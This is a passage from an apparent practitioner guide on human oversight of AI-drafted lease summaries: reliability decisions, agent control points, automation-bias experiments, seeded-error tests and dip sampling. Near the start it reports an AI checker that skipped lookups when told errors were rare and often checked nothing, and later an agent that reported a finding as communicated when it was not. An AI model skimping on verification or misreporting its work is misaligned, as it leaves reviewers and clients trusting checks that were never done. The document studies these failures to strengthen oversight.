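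Citations gave little protection either. In the cases with a misleading document, 58% of the seriously wrong statements cited that document. A program that checked only that the citation was genuine would have let them through.

An automated checker may also look less carefully if told the draft is probably fine. Lijo had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs, each with nine figures it could look up. In one experiment, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true rate, no errors got through. When it gave a rate of 3%, the model looked up about seven fewer figures per brief and let an error through in 22.5% of the briefs. Warning the model to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing. The model corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that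 exposed it.

The adviser can avoid this by programming its checker to look up all 25 facts every time and leaving the tool's track record out of the prompt. It should use the results to show the surveyor where to look, and she should still do her review when the checker finds no problems.

### Writing a reliability decision

RICS requires a written decision on the reliability of any AI output that materially affects the service. According to Jenner Pullinger and Rowlands, the decision must record any relevant assumptions, the main concerns about reliability (including that of the underlying data), the reason for each concern, whether anything could lessen it, and how it affects the output's overall reliability. It must end by stating whether the output can reasonably serve its intended purpose. A suitably qualified, named surveyor must write or supervise the decision and accept responsibility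 for the output's use.

Firms that produce outputs in high volume can generally take random samples instead of writing a decision for each one. The adviser might argue that 5,000 summaries a year qualify. But its surveyors already review every draft, and each client relies on a particular summary, so it records a decision each time. This is one for an invented property:

| Item | Reliability decision, 14 October 2026 |
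|---|---|
| Output and purpose | AI draft summary of the lease of the first floor, 12 Mill Street, for a surveyor to correct and send to a client who is considering buying the building |
| Assumption | The seller's solicitor has supplied the whole lease and the only later deed, dated 3 May 2022 |
| Concern: break conditions | The tool omitted these from 3 of 20 test leases. I read clause 8 in full. The draft left out the tenant's duty to give vacant possession, and I have added it |
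| Concern: training data | The supplier has not described it, so the tool may handle English leases poorly. I checked all 25 facts against the lease and the deed |
| Concern: missing documents | Deeds were missing from 5 of 40 pilot uploads. I have asked the solicitor to confirm that there are no others and am waiting for a reply |
| Effect on reliability | My corrections deal with the first two concerns. The third remains, and the summary tells the client so |
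| Conclusion | With these corrections, the draft can reasonably be used for its purpose |
| Responsible surveyor | Helen Marsh MRICS |

The firm can fill in the standing concerns in advance, which keeps the paperwork to a few minutes. It should leave the surveyor to write what she read and changed, because a pre-typed statement such as "I read clause 8 in full" would not show whether she had read it.

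The wording of an output's purpose also matters, because a surveyor who decides that the output can't reasonably serve that purpose must tell the client in writing, with her reasons or a summary of them. A draft that needs one correction is still usable as a draft, but she should tell the client if it is so poor that she has to discard it and start again.

### Placing control points for AI agents

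Suppose the adviser later buys an agent that reads every lease in a building, enters the key dates in the client's diary and emails the client a list of deadlines. A wrong date may already be in the diary by the time a surveyor sees the email, so the firm needs control points before the agent enters the dates.

The FRC suggests that a control point can come when an intermediate result is ready, when the agent wants to take a certain kind of action, or after a set amount of time or activity. Firms should choose points where serious errors are likely and a person could catch them. In the Berlin experiment by Eminovic and colleagues, 45% of serious errors arose when an agent wrote its entry and 55% when it reported the task as complete. None arose while it was only reading documents. That is a good reason to let an agent read freely but stop it for review before it writes to a record or closes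 a job.

The adviser would put the first control point earlier still, after the agent has listed the documents it found and how it plans to proceed. A missing deed is easy to add at that stage, but would spoil every later step if nobody noticed it. The agent would stop again before changing the diary, sending the email or marking the work complete. In a large building, it would also stop after the first five leases, in case it has misread them all in the same way.

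An agent can also ask for help when it is unsure, as the FRC's hypothetical contract tool does. This is a useful addition to fixed control points but a poor substitute for them, because stated confidence did little to identify errors in Ahuja's summaries.

A surveyor can judge almost nothing from a message that reads "Approve 14 diary entries?" She needs to see each proposed date next to the one it replaces, the passage it is based on, any document that conflicts with it, and anything the agent looked for but couldn't find. One of the Berlin cases shows why the origin of a passage matters. A CT scan had revealed a blood clot in a patient's lung, and nobody had recorded telling the doctor. The agent correctly noted this, but it also included a finding from the previous day's chest X-ray and listed that finding as communicated. A hurried reader might have concluded that someone had already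 passed on the CT results. A reviewer who could see that the entry came from the X-ray would have had a fair chance of catching the mistake.

The surveyor must also be able to correct an entry, send the agent back or stop it. If the surveyor can only approve, the control point delays the work and gives them very little control over it.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Some lawyers doubt that this checking is worth it. Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that any efficiency gained from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to verify its output by hand, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible. He describes this as a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

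A practitioner's reply, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that the argument isn't backed by timings. It argues that lawyers already verify the work of juniors and experts, and that editing a decent draft is quicker than starting from nothing. A commenter with more than thirty years in practice answered that a textbook doesn't send anyone searching for a case that never existed, and that proving that a case doesn't exist can take a long time. Both have a point, but the commenter is concerned with legal research, while the reply also draws on drafting.

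The measurements support neither a general paradox nor suppliers' larger promises. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which people who reviewed uncontested debt cases with a purpose-built AI assistant were faster and more accurate than those without it. It also describes an earlier experiment with 206 law students, in which AI highlighting of a legal complaint cut the time taken by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time. Highlighting keeps the reader in the original document, so there is less to verify. The adviser might get more from its tool if the tool marked the relevant clauses in the lease as well as summarising them.

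Review time limits how much faster AI can make the work. Lijo reanalysed an OpenAI study of professional tasks in which experts took 404 minutes on average to do the work themselves and 109 minutes to review an AI version. If someone reviews every output, the work can't become more than about 3.7 times faster, even if the AI is instant and always right. The adviser's work can become at most three times faster, because a 90-minute job still needs a 30-minute review.

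Time savings can also obscure a drop in quality. In an experiment that Lijo cites, management consultants using GPT-4, a model now long out of date, spent 26 minutes on a task chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, while consultants without it spent 38 minutes. But only 60% of those using GPT-4 got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without it. Lijo calculates that the tool was worth using on this task only if a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes to correct.

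The adviser can do the same calculation. Suppose a five-minute skim catches none of the faulty drafts and a 30-minute review catches three in four. Over 100 drafts, the fuller review takes about 42 more hours and stops three material errors, or about 14 hours per error. Missing a break condition would be much worse than spending those 14 hours. One summary in 100 would then reach a client with a material error, fewer than when surveyors wrote them by hand, and the firm would still save an hour per summary.

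If the surveyors catch only half of the faulty drafts, 2% of summaries will go out with errors, compared with 1.5% when they are written by hand. The firm would save 200 hours for every additional error. It would keep those hours while the client bore the loss, though some partners might still think the exchange fair. That is a good reason to have set the 63% limit before anyone knew how well the surveyors would do.

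## Testing whether practitioners catch AI errors

The adviser approved its lease tool on condition that surveyors catch at least 63% of the faulty drafts, and it allowed three months to test whether they do. Experiments on people who check AI output suggest that their catch rate depends heavily on the kind of error.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes them using terms from older research on automation. In a commission error, a person gives up a correct judgement because the machine suggests something else. In an omission error, they miss something because the machine didn't flag it. A surveyor makes a commission error if she reads 2028 in the lease, sees 2031 in the draft and decides she must have misread the lease. She makes an omission error if she overlooks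 a break condition because the draft doesn't mention it.

### Experiments with wrong AI output

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the best-known experiment, from 2023, along with later work. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had made it up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

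A smaller study tested for omission errors. Ten NHS breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the five answers were right, so the teachers could add up the fair mark, which was 8 for some teachers and 2 for the rest. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and told the others that an AI had.

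When the fair mark was 8, the teachers' own marks differed from it by an average of 1.38 points if they thought a colleague had done the marking and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 22%. When the fair mark was 2, the label made no detectable difference.

The researchers focus on the label, but the teachers did poorly whichever label they saw. The mark they were checking was wrong by three points, and even with the answer in front of them, they left roughly half of that error in place when the mark was too harsh and about 60% when it was too generous. A firm that worries only about excessive trust in AI may overlook how reluctant people are to overrule anyone's finished work.

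In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Whether workers caught an error depended most on what kind of error it was. They caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of real figures copied from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the rules for what counts as a valid figure, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

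These workers weren't professionals, and a surveyor should do better on leases than they did on emissions tables, but expertise may help less than one would hope. Digital Health Insights reports on two experiments in which an AI wrongly classified fictional patients as more or less responsive to a treatment. Physicians saw results that contradicted the classification but were no better at noticing the error than lay people had been in an earlier study.

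### Why the Swedish radiologists did better

A large Swedish trial seems to contradict all this. Gommers and colleagues published its final results in January 2026, and Sánchez summarises them. The researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and false alarms were equally rare in both groups. AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, mainly because the software's risk scores sent most mammograms to one radiologist instead of two.

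The trial counts every woman screened, including the great majority for whom the software was right or made no difference, while the 2023 figures come only from cases in which the researchers had made the advice wrong. Radiologists could therefore follow bad advice whenever they received it and still find more cancers overall, if bad advice was rare enough.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an AI's answers led physicians to correct some errors and make others. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw the AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 171 of the 736 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the physician switched to the right answer in 110 of them. The physician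 was right at first and the AI wrong in only 48 decisions, and the physician gave up the correct answer in 17 of those.

These physicians followed bad advice about a third of the time but had few chances to do so. If they had behaved the same way with a worse AI, one that gave them more than about 1.8 chances to be misled for every chance to be corrected, they would have done better without it.

The difficulty of checking probably matters too. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to something a clinician can easily inspect, such as a marked area on a mammogram. Checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a 2024 trial on difficult cases, physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians using GPT-4 had better advice than their own but apparently couldn't tell when to take it. This explanation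 is a hypothesis that the trial didn't test, but it agrees with a finding reported in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

Checking a lease summary involves two kinds of work. A clause number beside an expiry date shows the adviser where to check, like a marked area on a mammogram. Spotting a missing condition or a vague description of a repairing duty is closer to making a diagnosis. The adviser therefore needs a detection rate for each kind of error as well as an overall rate.

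### Planting errors in live work

Airports have tested baggage screeners with planted threats for more than twenty years. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, the software displays a message that the threat was artificial. If the screener lets it through, the software immediately reports the miss so the screener can learn from it.

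Medical laboratories use proficiency testing. In the United States, an outside organisation typically sends a laboratory five samples at a time, three times a year, and compares the results with known answers. The laboratory must test these samples alongside its patients' samples, with its ordinary staff and methods, so that the results reflect its routine work and not just the skill of its best technician. It must not send the samples to another laboratory, or discuss the results with one before the deadline.

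A good test of surveyors combines both methods. The surveyor doesn't know which draft contains the planted mistake, or seeded error, as with screeners. The draft goes to whoever would normally review it, with the usual time allowed, as in the laboratory.

The adviser spread 40 seeded errors over eight weeks, so each of its ten surveyors received four. Ten were wrong dates or figures, ten were terms that the lease didn't contain, ten distorted a clause's meaning, and ten were omissions. The process for each was as follows:

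1. A surveyor from the valuation team wrote the error, using mistakes the tool had made in the August test as models. A second surveyor confirmed that it was material and that a careful reader could find it from the lease.
2. The IT manager put it into a new draft before the reviewer opened it. He recorded its position and the correct text in a log that the lease team couldn't see, and locked the summary so that nobody could send it out.
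3. When the reviewer signed the summary, a message told her what the error was and whether she had found it. If she had missed it, she restored the correct text and signed again.
4. The compliance officer compared the final summary with the log and unlocked it.

The lock is the most important part of the process. It has to stay on by default, so that if the compliance officer is ill, the summary is delayed rather than sent out with the seeded error. The firm also has to stop anyone from copying a seeded date into a client's diary before the review is finished, and it shouldn't seed summaries that a client needs the same day. The firm keeps seeded versions out of the client's file so that a colleague doesn't later mistake one for the real summary.

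A firm that can't build a reliable lock can use leases from finished jobs if it has consent to reuse them. Forty extra reviews at half an hour each take only 20 hours, and no client is waiting for the result. However, surveyors may recognise an old lease. A hospital should accept the same risk and use archived scans, because a false finding in a live patient record could mislead another doctor before the reviewer reaches it.

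Seeded errors also have to be left out of the correction rate, which is the share of drafts in which surveyors correct a material error. Otherwise the tool will appear to have got worse during the test.

### When errors are too common

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed bags. Participants missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Later experiments suggested that people searching for rare objects mostly become more willing to answer "nothing there", rather than less able to see the objects.

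This is a weakness of any test that packs many errors into a short session, including the 2023 mammography experiment, where 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong. The adviser's test has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its surveyors reviewed 800 drafts in the eight weeks. The tool by itself would have got about 32 of them (4%) wrong, and the seeded errors raised the share of faulty drafts to about 9%. The surveyors also knew a test was under way and may well have been more careful than usual, so the firm should treat the result as somewhat better than their normal performance.

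After the first test, the adviser could seed one error per surveyor each month. That would be 120 errors in 5,000 drafts a year, or 2.4%, which is closer to ordinary conditions. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that serious AI failures can be too rare to correct the trust people build through months of satisfactory use. Seeded errors may keep surveyors alert by regularly reminding them that a draft can be wrong, without harming a client.

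### Consent and fair use of the results

Before the test started, the firm told its surveyors the purpose, the period it would cover, who would see the results and how the firm would use them. It kept secret only which errors it would plant and when. A secret test might give a more realistic detection rate, but a surveyor who discovers that colleagues have been planting mistakes in her work has good reason to distrust the next request to report an error.

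Asking surveyors to agree to the tests is courteous, but in the UK their agreement probably isn't enough legally. Results about a named surveyor are personal data. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, warns that consent is rarely a suitable legal basis for monitoring workers, because they may not feel free to refuse their employer. The firm's lawyer should identify and document another basis, such as legitimate interests.

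Four errors are far too few to rank individuals. Suppose every surveyor catches 65% of errors on average. Each would have about a 13% chance of finding at most one of the four, and in a team of ten there would be a 74% chance that at least one person did that badly by chance. A firm that disciplined the lowest scorer would very likely punish someone who reviews as well as everyone else.

The adviser therefore agreed to judge the team as a whole and to use individual results only for private feedback. A surveyor is less likely to miss all four errors through bad luck (the chance is about 1.5%), so the tool owner checks the logs when that happens. If the logs show that the surveyor never opened the leases, as in the earlier example, the firm can act on that evidence instead of the test score.

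### What 26 out of 40 means

The surveyors found 26 of the 40 seeded errors, a detection rate of 65%. With only 40 errors to find, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 78%. If the tool produces 200 faulty drafts a year, about 70 will pass review, though the number could plausibly be between 44 and 101. The adviser's surveyors used to make about 75 material errors in the same number of handwritten summaries.

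The result is just above the 63% limit. One more miss would have put the team at 62.5%, the rate at which AI-drafted and handwritten summaries are equally good. If the team's true catch rate is 65%, the firm would need a test with about 1,400 seeded errors to show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 62.5%. It would do better to spend that time improving the reviews.

The place to start is with omissions and distortions, which the surveyors missed most often. They found four of the ten omissions and five of the ten distortions, compared with eight of the ten invented terms and nine of the ten wrong dates and figures. Ten errors of each kind is a small sample, but the order resembles the one Beck and colleagues found, in which simple copying errors were easiest to catch.

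The overall catch rate also depends on the mix of errors. The adviser seeded equal numbers of each kind in the test. If half of the tool's real errors are omissions and the rest divide equally among the other three kinds, the surveyors would catch only about 57% of them, and 87 faulty summaries a year would reach clients instead of 70. The tool's 4% error rate is also uncertain. The valuation partner let the approval stand, but she asked for a change in how surveyors check for omissions and for a second test.

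### Sensitivity and response bias

A surveyor could reach a detection rate of 100% by objecting to every draft, so the firm also needs the team's false alarm rate, the share of sound drafts in which a surveyor reports a material error. At the adviser, the false alarm rate was 10%. Each time, a colleague checked the clause and found that the draft was right. The firm requires this second check because a surveyor who "corrects" a sound draft introduces an error.

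Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It was developed to describe how people pick out faint signals from noise. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker propose applying it to people who oversee AI. The theory assumes that each draft raises some suspicion in the surveyor, which tends to be higher for faulty drafts, and that she objects when her suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), measures how well her suspicion distinguishes faulty drafts from sound ones. Response bias describes where she sets the threshold.

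To calculate d′, the firm converts each rate into a z-score, its position on a standard normal curve, and subtracts:

d′ = z(0.65) − z(0.10) = 0.39 − (−1.28) = 1.67

A surveyor who objected to faulty and sound drafts equally often would have a d′ of zero. The usual measure of response bias, c, is minus half the sum of the same z-scores:

c = −(0.39 − 1.28) ÷ 2 = 0.45

A positive value means the surveyors lean towards accepting drafts. This is natural when 96% of drafts are fine, but it lets more errors through. The table shows what would happen if they kept the same sensitivity and moved only the threshold.

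| Surveyors' habit | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Faulty drafts passed a year | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to object | 2% | 35% | 130 | 96 |
| As tested | 10% | 65% | 70 | 480 |
| Quick to object | 20% | 80% | About 40 | 960 |

Moving from the middle row to the last would stop about 30 more errors a year but add 480 false alarms. At ten minutes each, the false alarms would take 80 hours to clear up, or less than three hours for each extra error stopped. That is worthwhile for lease summaries, so the tool owner should tell surveyors to raise doubts more readily. The exact figures depend on the theory's assumption that suspicion follows two normal curves of equal width, which the adviser has too little data to test.

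Small details of a process can change how readily people reject a figure. Half of the workers in the study by Beck and colleagues had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer wrong figures and fewer right ones than the other workers, and their overall accuracy barely changed. The extra typing made them less willing to object without making them worse at telling wrong figures from right ones. The adviser could let a surveyor flag a doubtful item with one click and work out the correction afterwards.

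Reviewers can also be too suspicious. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and, on average, performed no better with them. The adviser would not notice this problem if it measured only missed errors.

### Second readings and first answers

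Seeded errors are imitations, so the adviser also wants to know whether surveyors catch the tool's own mistakes. In a blind second reading, another surveyor reviews the same draft without seeing what the first one changed. The first surveyor's estimated detection rate is the share of the errors found by the second surveyor that the first had also found.

Second readings take much longer than seeding. In 300 drafts, which would take 150 hours to reread, the tool would make about 12 material errors. A second surveyor who catches 65% of them would find eight, and the first might have found five of those. That puts the first surveyor's detection rate at 63%, with an interval from 31% to 86%. This estimate is also likely to be too high, because both surveyors will tend to miss the same difficult errors. Second readings are more useful for discovering kinds of error that nobody thought to seed.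 They differ from dip samples, which estimate how many errors remain in finished work.

The firm can learn more from each review if the surveyor answers before she sees the AI's draft. She reads the lease, writes down the break date and any conditions, and then opens the draft. The firm then has her first answer, the tool's answer and her final answer, as Chanda's team had for its physicians. It can count how often she corrected a mistake after seeing the draft and how often she abandoned a correct answer. If she records only her final answer, the firm can't tell whether an error came from misreading the lease or from reading it correctly and then deferring to the tool.

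### Which remedies work

Training in the general limits of AI doesn't seem to be enough. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received sound suggestions. The other received some with deliberate, clinically significant errors and reasoned significantly less accurately. Sánchez points out that because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

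Familiarity with technology offers no obvious protection either. Among the Greek teachers, the younger, more educated and more technologically confident ones deferred most to the harsh AI mark, although the differences between groups were uncertain. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that it isn't enough to tell people AI can be wrong, and that they need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. Her team is developing a course based on this principle, which is plausible but untested. The feedback from seeded errors applies the same principle with almost no extra work, since each surveyor sees exactly what she missed.

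Making people commit to an answer first is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't eliminate automation bias. All the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues answered before they saw the AI's advice, and some still abandoned correct answers. No group saw the advice first, so the study can't show how much the order helped. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a randomised trial from the same year in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

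Even so, the adviser should adopt it for break rights, where its surveyors had their worst result. They already have to read the break clause in the lease, so reading it before the draft takes no longer, and writing down the conditions takes a minute or two. A surveyor who has just written down three conditions is more likely to notice that the draft mentions only two. Doing this for all 25 facts would make less sense, since the surveyor would then be writing most of the summary herself.

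AI explanations can help or mislead, depending on their form. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis alone. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses had no clear benefit. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% for wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning.

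Some of that benefit may have come from better answers rather than better explanations. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. In cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. Bokov and colleagues also describe a 2023 experiment in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice.

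Citations are a form of explanation too, and they can be dangerous when they look convincing. Chanda and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong and physicians thought none of its sources supported it, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with only 8 of 23 when they thought a source did support it. The numbers are small, but the difference is large enough to be a serious warning for the adviser, whose tool puts a clause number beside every statement. Some of the seeded errors should therefore cite a real clause that appears to support them but doesn't.

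Shorter sessions are common in work that involves searching for rare events. European rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review before a break. Evidence from breast screening gives less support to the idea that shorter sessions help. In 2016, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reported a trial covering almost 1.2 million women in England. Two readers examined each batch of mammograms, either in the same order or in opposite orders so that they would tire at different points in the batch. Changing the order made no difference to the number of cancers they found.

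The adviser's surveyors review about two drafts a day, so they have little to gain from shorter sessions in a normal week. A team that has to deliver 60 summaries by Friday may have more to gain, and the firm could seed a few errors in a busy week to see whether the detection rate falls. Paying for accuracy looks no more promising. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no meaningful effect in the study by Beck and colleagues, though the bonus was only 75 pence.

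### Losing the skill to check

All these tests assume that surveyors could write a good summary without the tool. After a few years of reviewing its drafts, they may no longer be able to, and surveyors who have lost the habit of reading leases closely will also be worse reviewers.

The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy at four centres in Poland, which Sánchez reviews. The centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen during the procedure. Budzyń and colleagues compared only colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed the 1,443 procedures. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after.

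That is a drop of about a fifth, and it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so something else may have changed between them. Venet Osmani, who works on clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, replied that the centres had also become much busier. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Sánchez adds that the mix of patients or the season could have contributed, and regards the result as an early signal.

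Three months also seems a short time for specialists to lose a skill they have practised for years. They could pick up a new habit in that time, such as waiting for the software to highlight something. A habit should be easier to reverse, but the study didn't follow the doctors long enough to find out.

Randomised trials have shown that similar software helps doctors find more adenomas while it is switched on. In one trial, the detection rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill in return if the software is nearly always available. The adviser can less easily accept that loss, because its surveyors need the skill every day to check the tool, and also when the tool is suspended.

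The adviser asks each surveyor to write one summary a month by hand before seeing the AI's draft. Each summary takes an extra hour, which adds up to 120 hours a year out of the roughly 5,000 that the tool saves. The tool owner scores both versions on the 25 facts, so she has 3,000 handwritten facts a year to compare with the August answer keys. She would learn much less by counting only summaries with a material error, because at the old rate of 1.5% she could expect about two a year.

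New recruits need more practice than that because they have not yet learned the skill. A trainee who starts by correcting drafts may learn what a summary looks like without learning how to find a break condition in a 60-page lease. The adviser has its trainees write their first 30 summaries without AI. The number is a guess, and the adviser will change it if trainees find fewer seeded errors than their colleagues.

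## Sampling finished work to estimate error rates

The seeded-error test suggests that about 1.4% of the summaries the adviser sends out contain a material error. That figure rests on two uncertain estimates and leaves out errors that arise after the tool has written its draft. A surveyor can mistype a date while correcting something else, or a later deed can arrive the day after she signs. The firm has to recheck some finished summaries to find out what clients received, and a check of randomly chosen summaries is called a dip sample.

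### What RICS requires

Jenner Pullinger and Rowlands make randomised dip samples mandatory for firms that use AI to automate an output or to produce outputs in high volume. RICS's *Responsible use of AI*, a page of answers to members' questions, confirms that firms are accountable even for outputs nobody scrutinised. A client who receives a faulty summary therefore has the same grounds for complaint whether or not the firm sampled it.

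The standard doesn't define "high volume" or specify whether a firm that already reviews every output must also sample. The adviser assumes the duty applies, but would sample anyway because its surveyors miss about a third of the seeded errors.

RICS considered requiring more. Its *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) summarises a consultation with 71 respondents. One suggestion was that a recognised third party should audit AI use, which the expert working group thought too onerous and costly. Another was that surveyors should consider ranges of uncertainty when deciding whether an output is reliable. The group declined because opinion on acceptable ranges is still changing. That is a fair reason not to set a limit, but a firm can state how uncertain its own result is without agreement on what is acceptable. Under the current rule, a firm that checks three summaries a year could argue that it complies.

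### Drawing and checking the sample

The adviser checks 60 summaries a quarter, as follows:

1. The compliance officer lists every summary the firm issued in the quarter, about 1,250 in all. The list includes urgent jobs and drafts that a surveyor largely rewrote.
2. A spreadsheet picks 60 of them at random. She runs it after the quarter ends, so nobody can take extra care over a summary they know the firm will check.
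3. She removes the original surveyor's name and sends the summary, with the whole property file, to a surveyor who had no part in the job. The AI draft stays out of the bundle.
4. The second reader writes down the 25 facts from the file before opening the summary, then compares the two, using the marking criteria from the August test. This takes about 45 minutes.
5. If the two differ, a third surveyor goes back to the lease and decides which is right, without knowing who wrote which answer.
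6. The tool owner reports how many summaries the firm checked, how many contained a material error, and the range of error rates consistent with that result.

*An Evaluation of the Quality of Plain Radiograph Interpretations by Radiology Trainees* describes a similar procedure that a hospital used to check its trainees' X-ray reports. Twice a month for a year, staff drew a random batch of reports, 508 in all. Two consultants read the images without seeing the trainees' reports and discussed any differences until they agreed. They then marked each trainee's report as accurate or graded its discrepancy.

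The hospital left out images it couldn't retrieve. The adviser should be wary of doing the same, because a job with a missing lease may well be one that went wrong. The adviser keeps such jobs in the sample, reports them separately and tries to find the documents.

### What a clean sample proves

In the first quarter, the second readers find no material errors in 60 summaries. The valuation partner asks whether surveyors can now spend less time on each review.

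Suppose the true error rate is p. A summary drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n summaries in a sample are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a completely clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For samples of more than about 30, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 60 clean summaries, the error rate could still be as high as 4.9%, more than three times the 1.5% in the firm's old handwritten work. The firm would need 299 clean summaries to get the limit below 1%.

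The clean result is also unsurprising. If 1.4% of issued summaries are faulty, a random sample of 60 will contain no faulty ones 43% of the time. The partner has learned that the reviews haven't collapsed, since a 5% error rate would have produced at least one faulty summary in 95% of such samples, but she has no evidence that surveyors can safely review less.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the same formula to plan small medical trials. In its example, up to 31% of patients who take initial doses of the cancer drug cisplatin permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Seven patients are enough only because 31% is such a high rate. To show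 a rate below its own 1.5%, the adviser would need 199 clean summaries, and if the true rate is 1.4%, it has only a 6% chance of getting them.

The adviser should therefore expect to find some errors as its samples grow, and when it does, it should report a confidence interval with the error rate. Four errors in 300 summaries would be a rate of 1.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 3.4%. Showing that a rate of 1.4% is below 1.5% would take more than 37,000 summaries, or over seven years of the firm's work.

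### Errors the second reader misses

The formula assumes that the second reader finds every error in the sample. When a drug trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied.

If second readers find only 70% of material errors, they will report errors in 0.7p of summaries. The formula then gives a limit for 0.7p, which the firm must divide by 0.7 to get the limit for p. With 299 clean summaries, the limit is about 1.4% instead of 1%, and with the adviser's 60, it is about 7% instead of 4.9%. The firm would need 427 clean summaries to bring the limit below 1%. It can estimate the share of errors that second readers find by planting a few in the sample, as it did with first reviews.

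Second readers also see errors that aren't there. In the seeded-error test, surveyors wrongly objected to 10% of sound drafts. If second readers do the same in a sample of 300 with four real errors, they will find about three of the errors and raise about 30 false alarms. Without the third surveyor, the firm would report an error rate of 11%.

Äijö, Elgort and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard*, simulated this problem in radiology. They gave 100 imaginary radiologists a true error rate of 17% and had equally imperfect colleagues, on average, review 90 scans from each. Counting every disagreement as the first radiologist's error overstated the rate by 9.4 percentage points. For example, when the original report found no injury and the reviewer saw a moderate one, the reviewer was right 60% of the time, the original report was right 34%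 of the time, and both were wrong 6% of the time.

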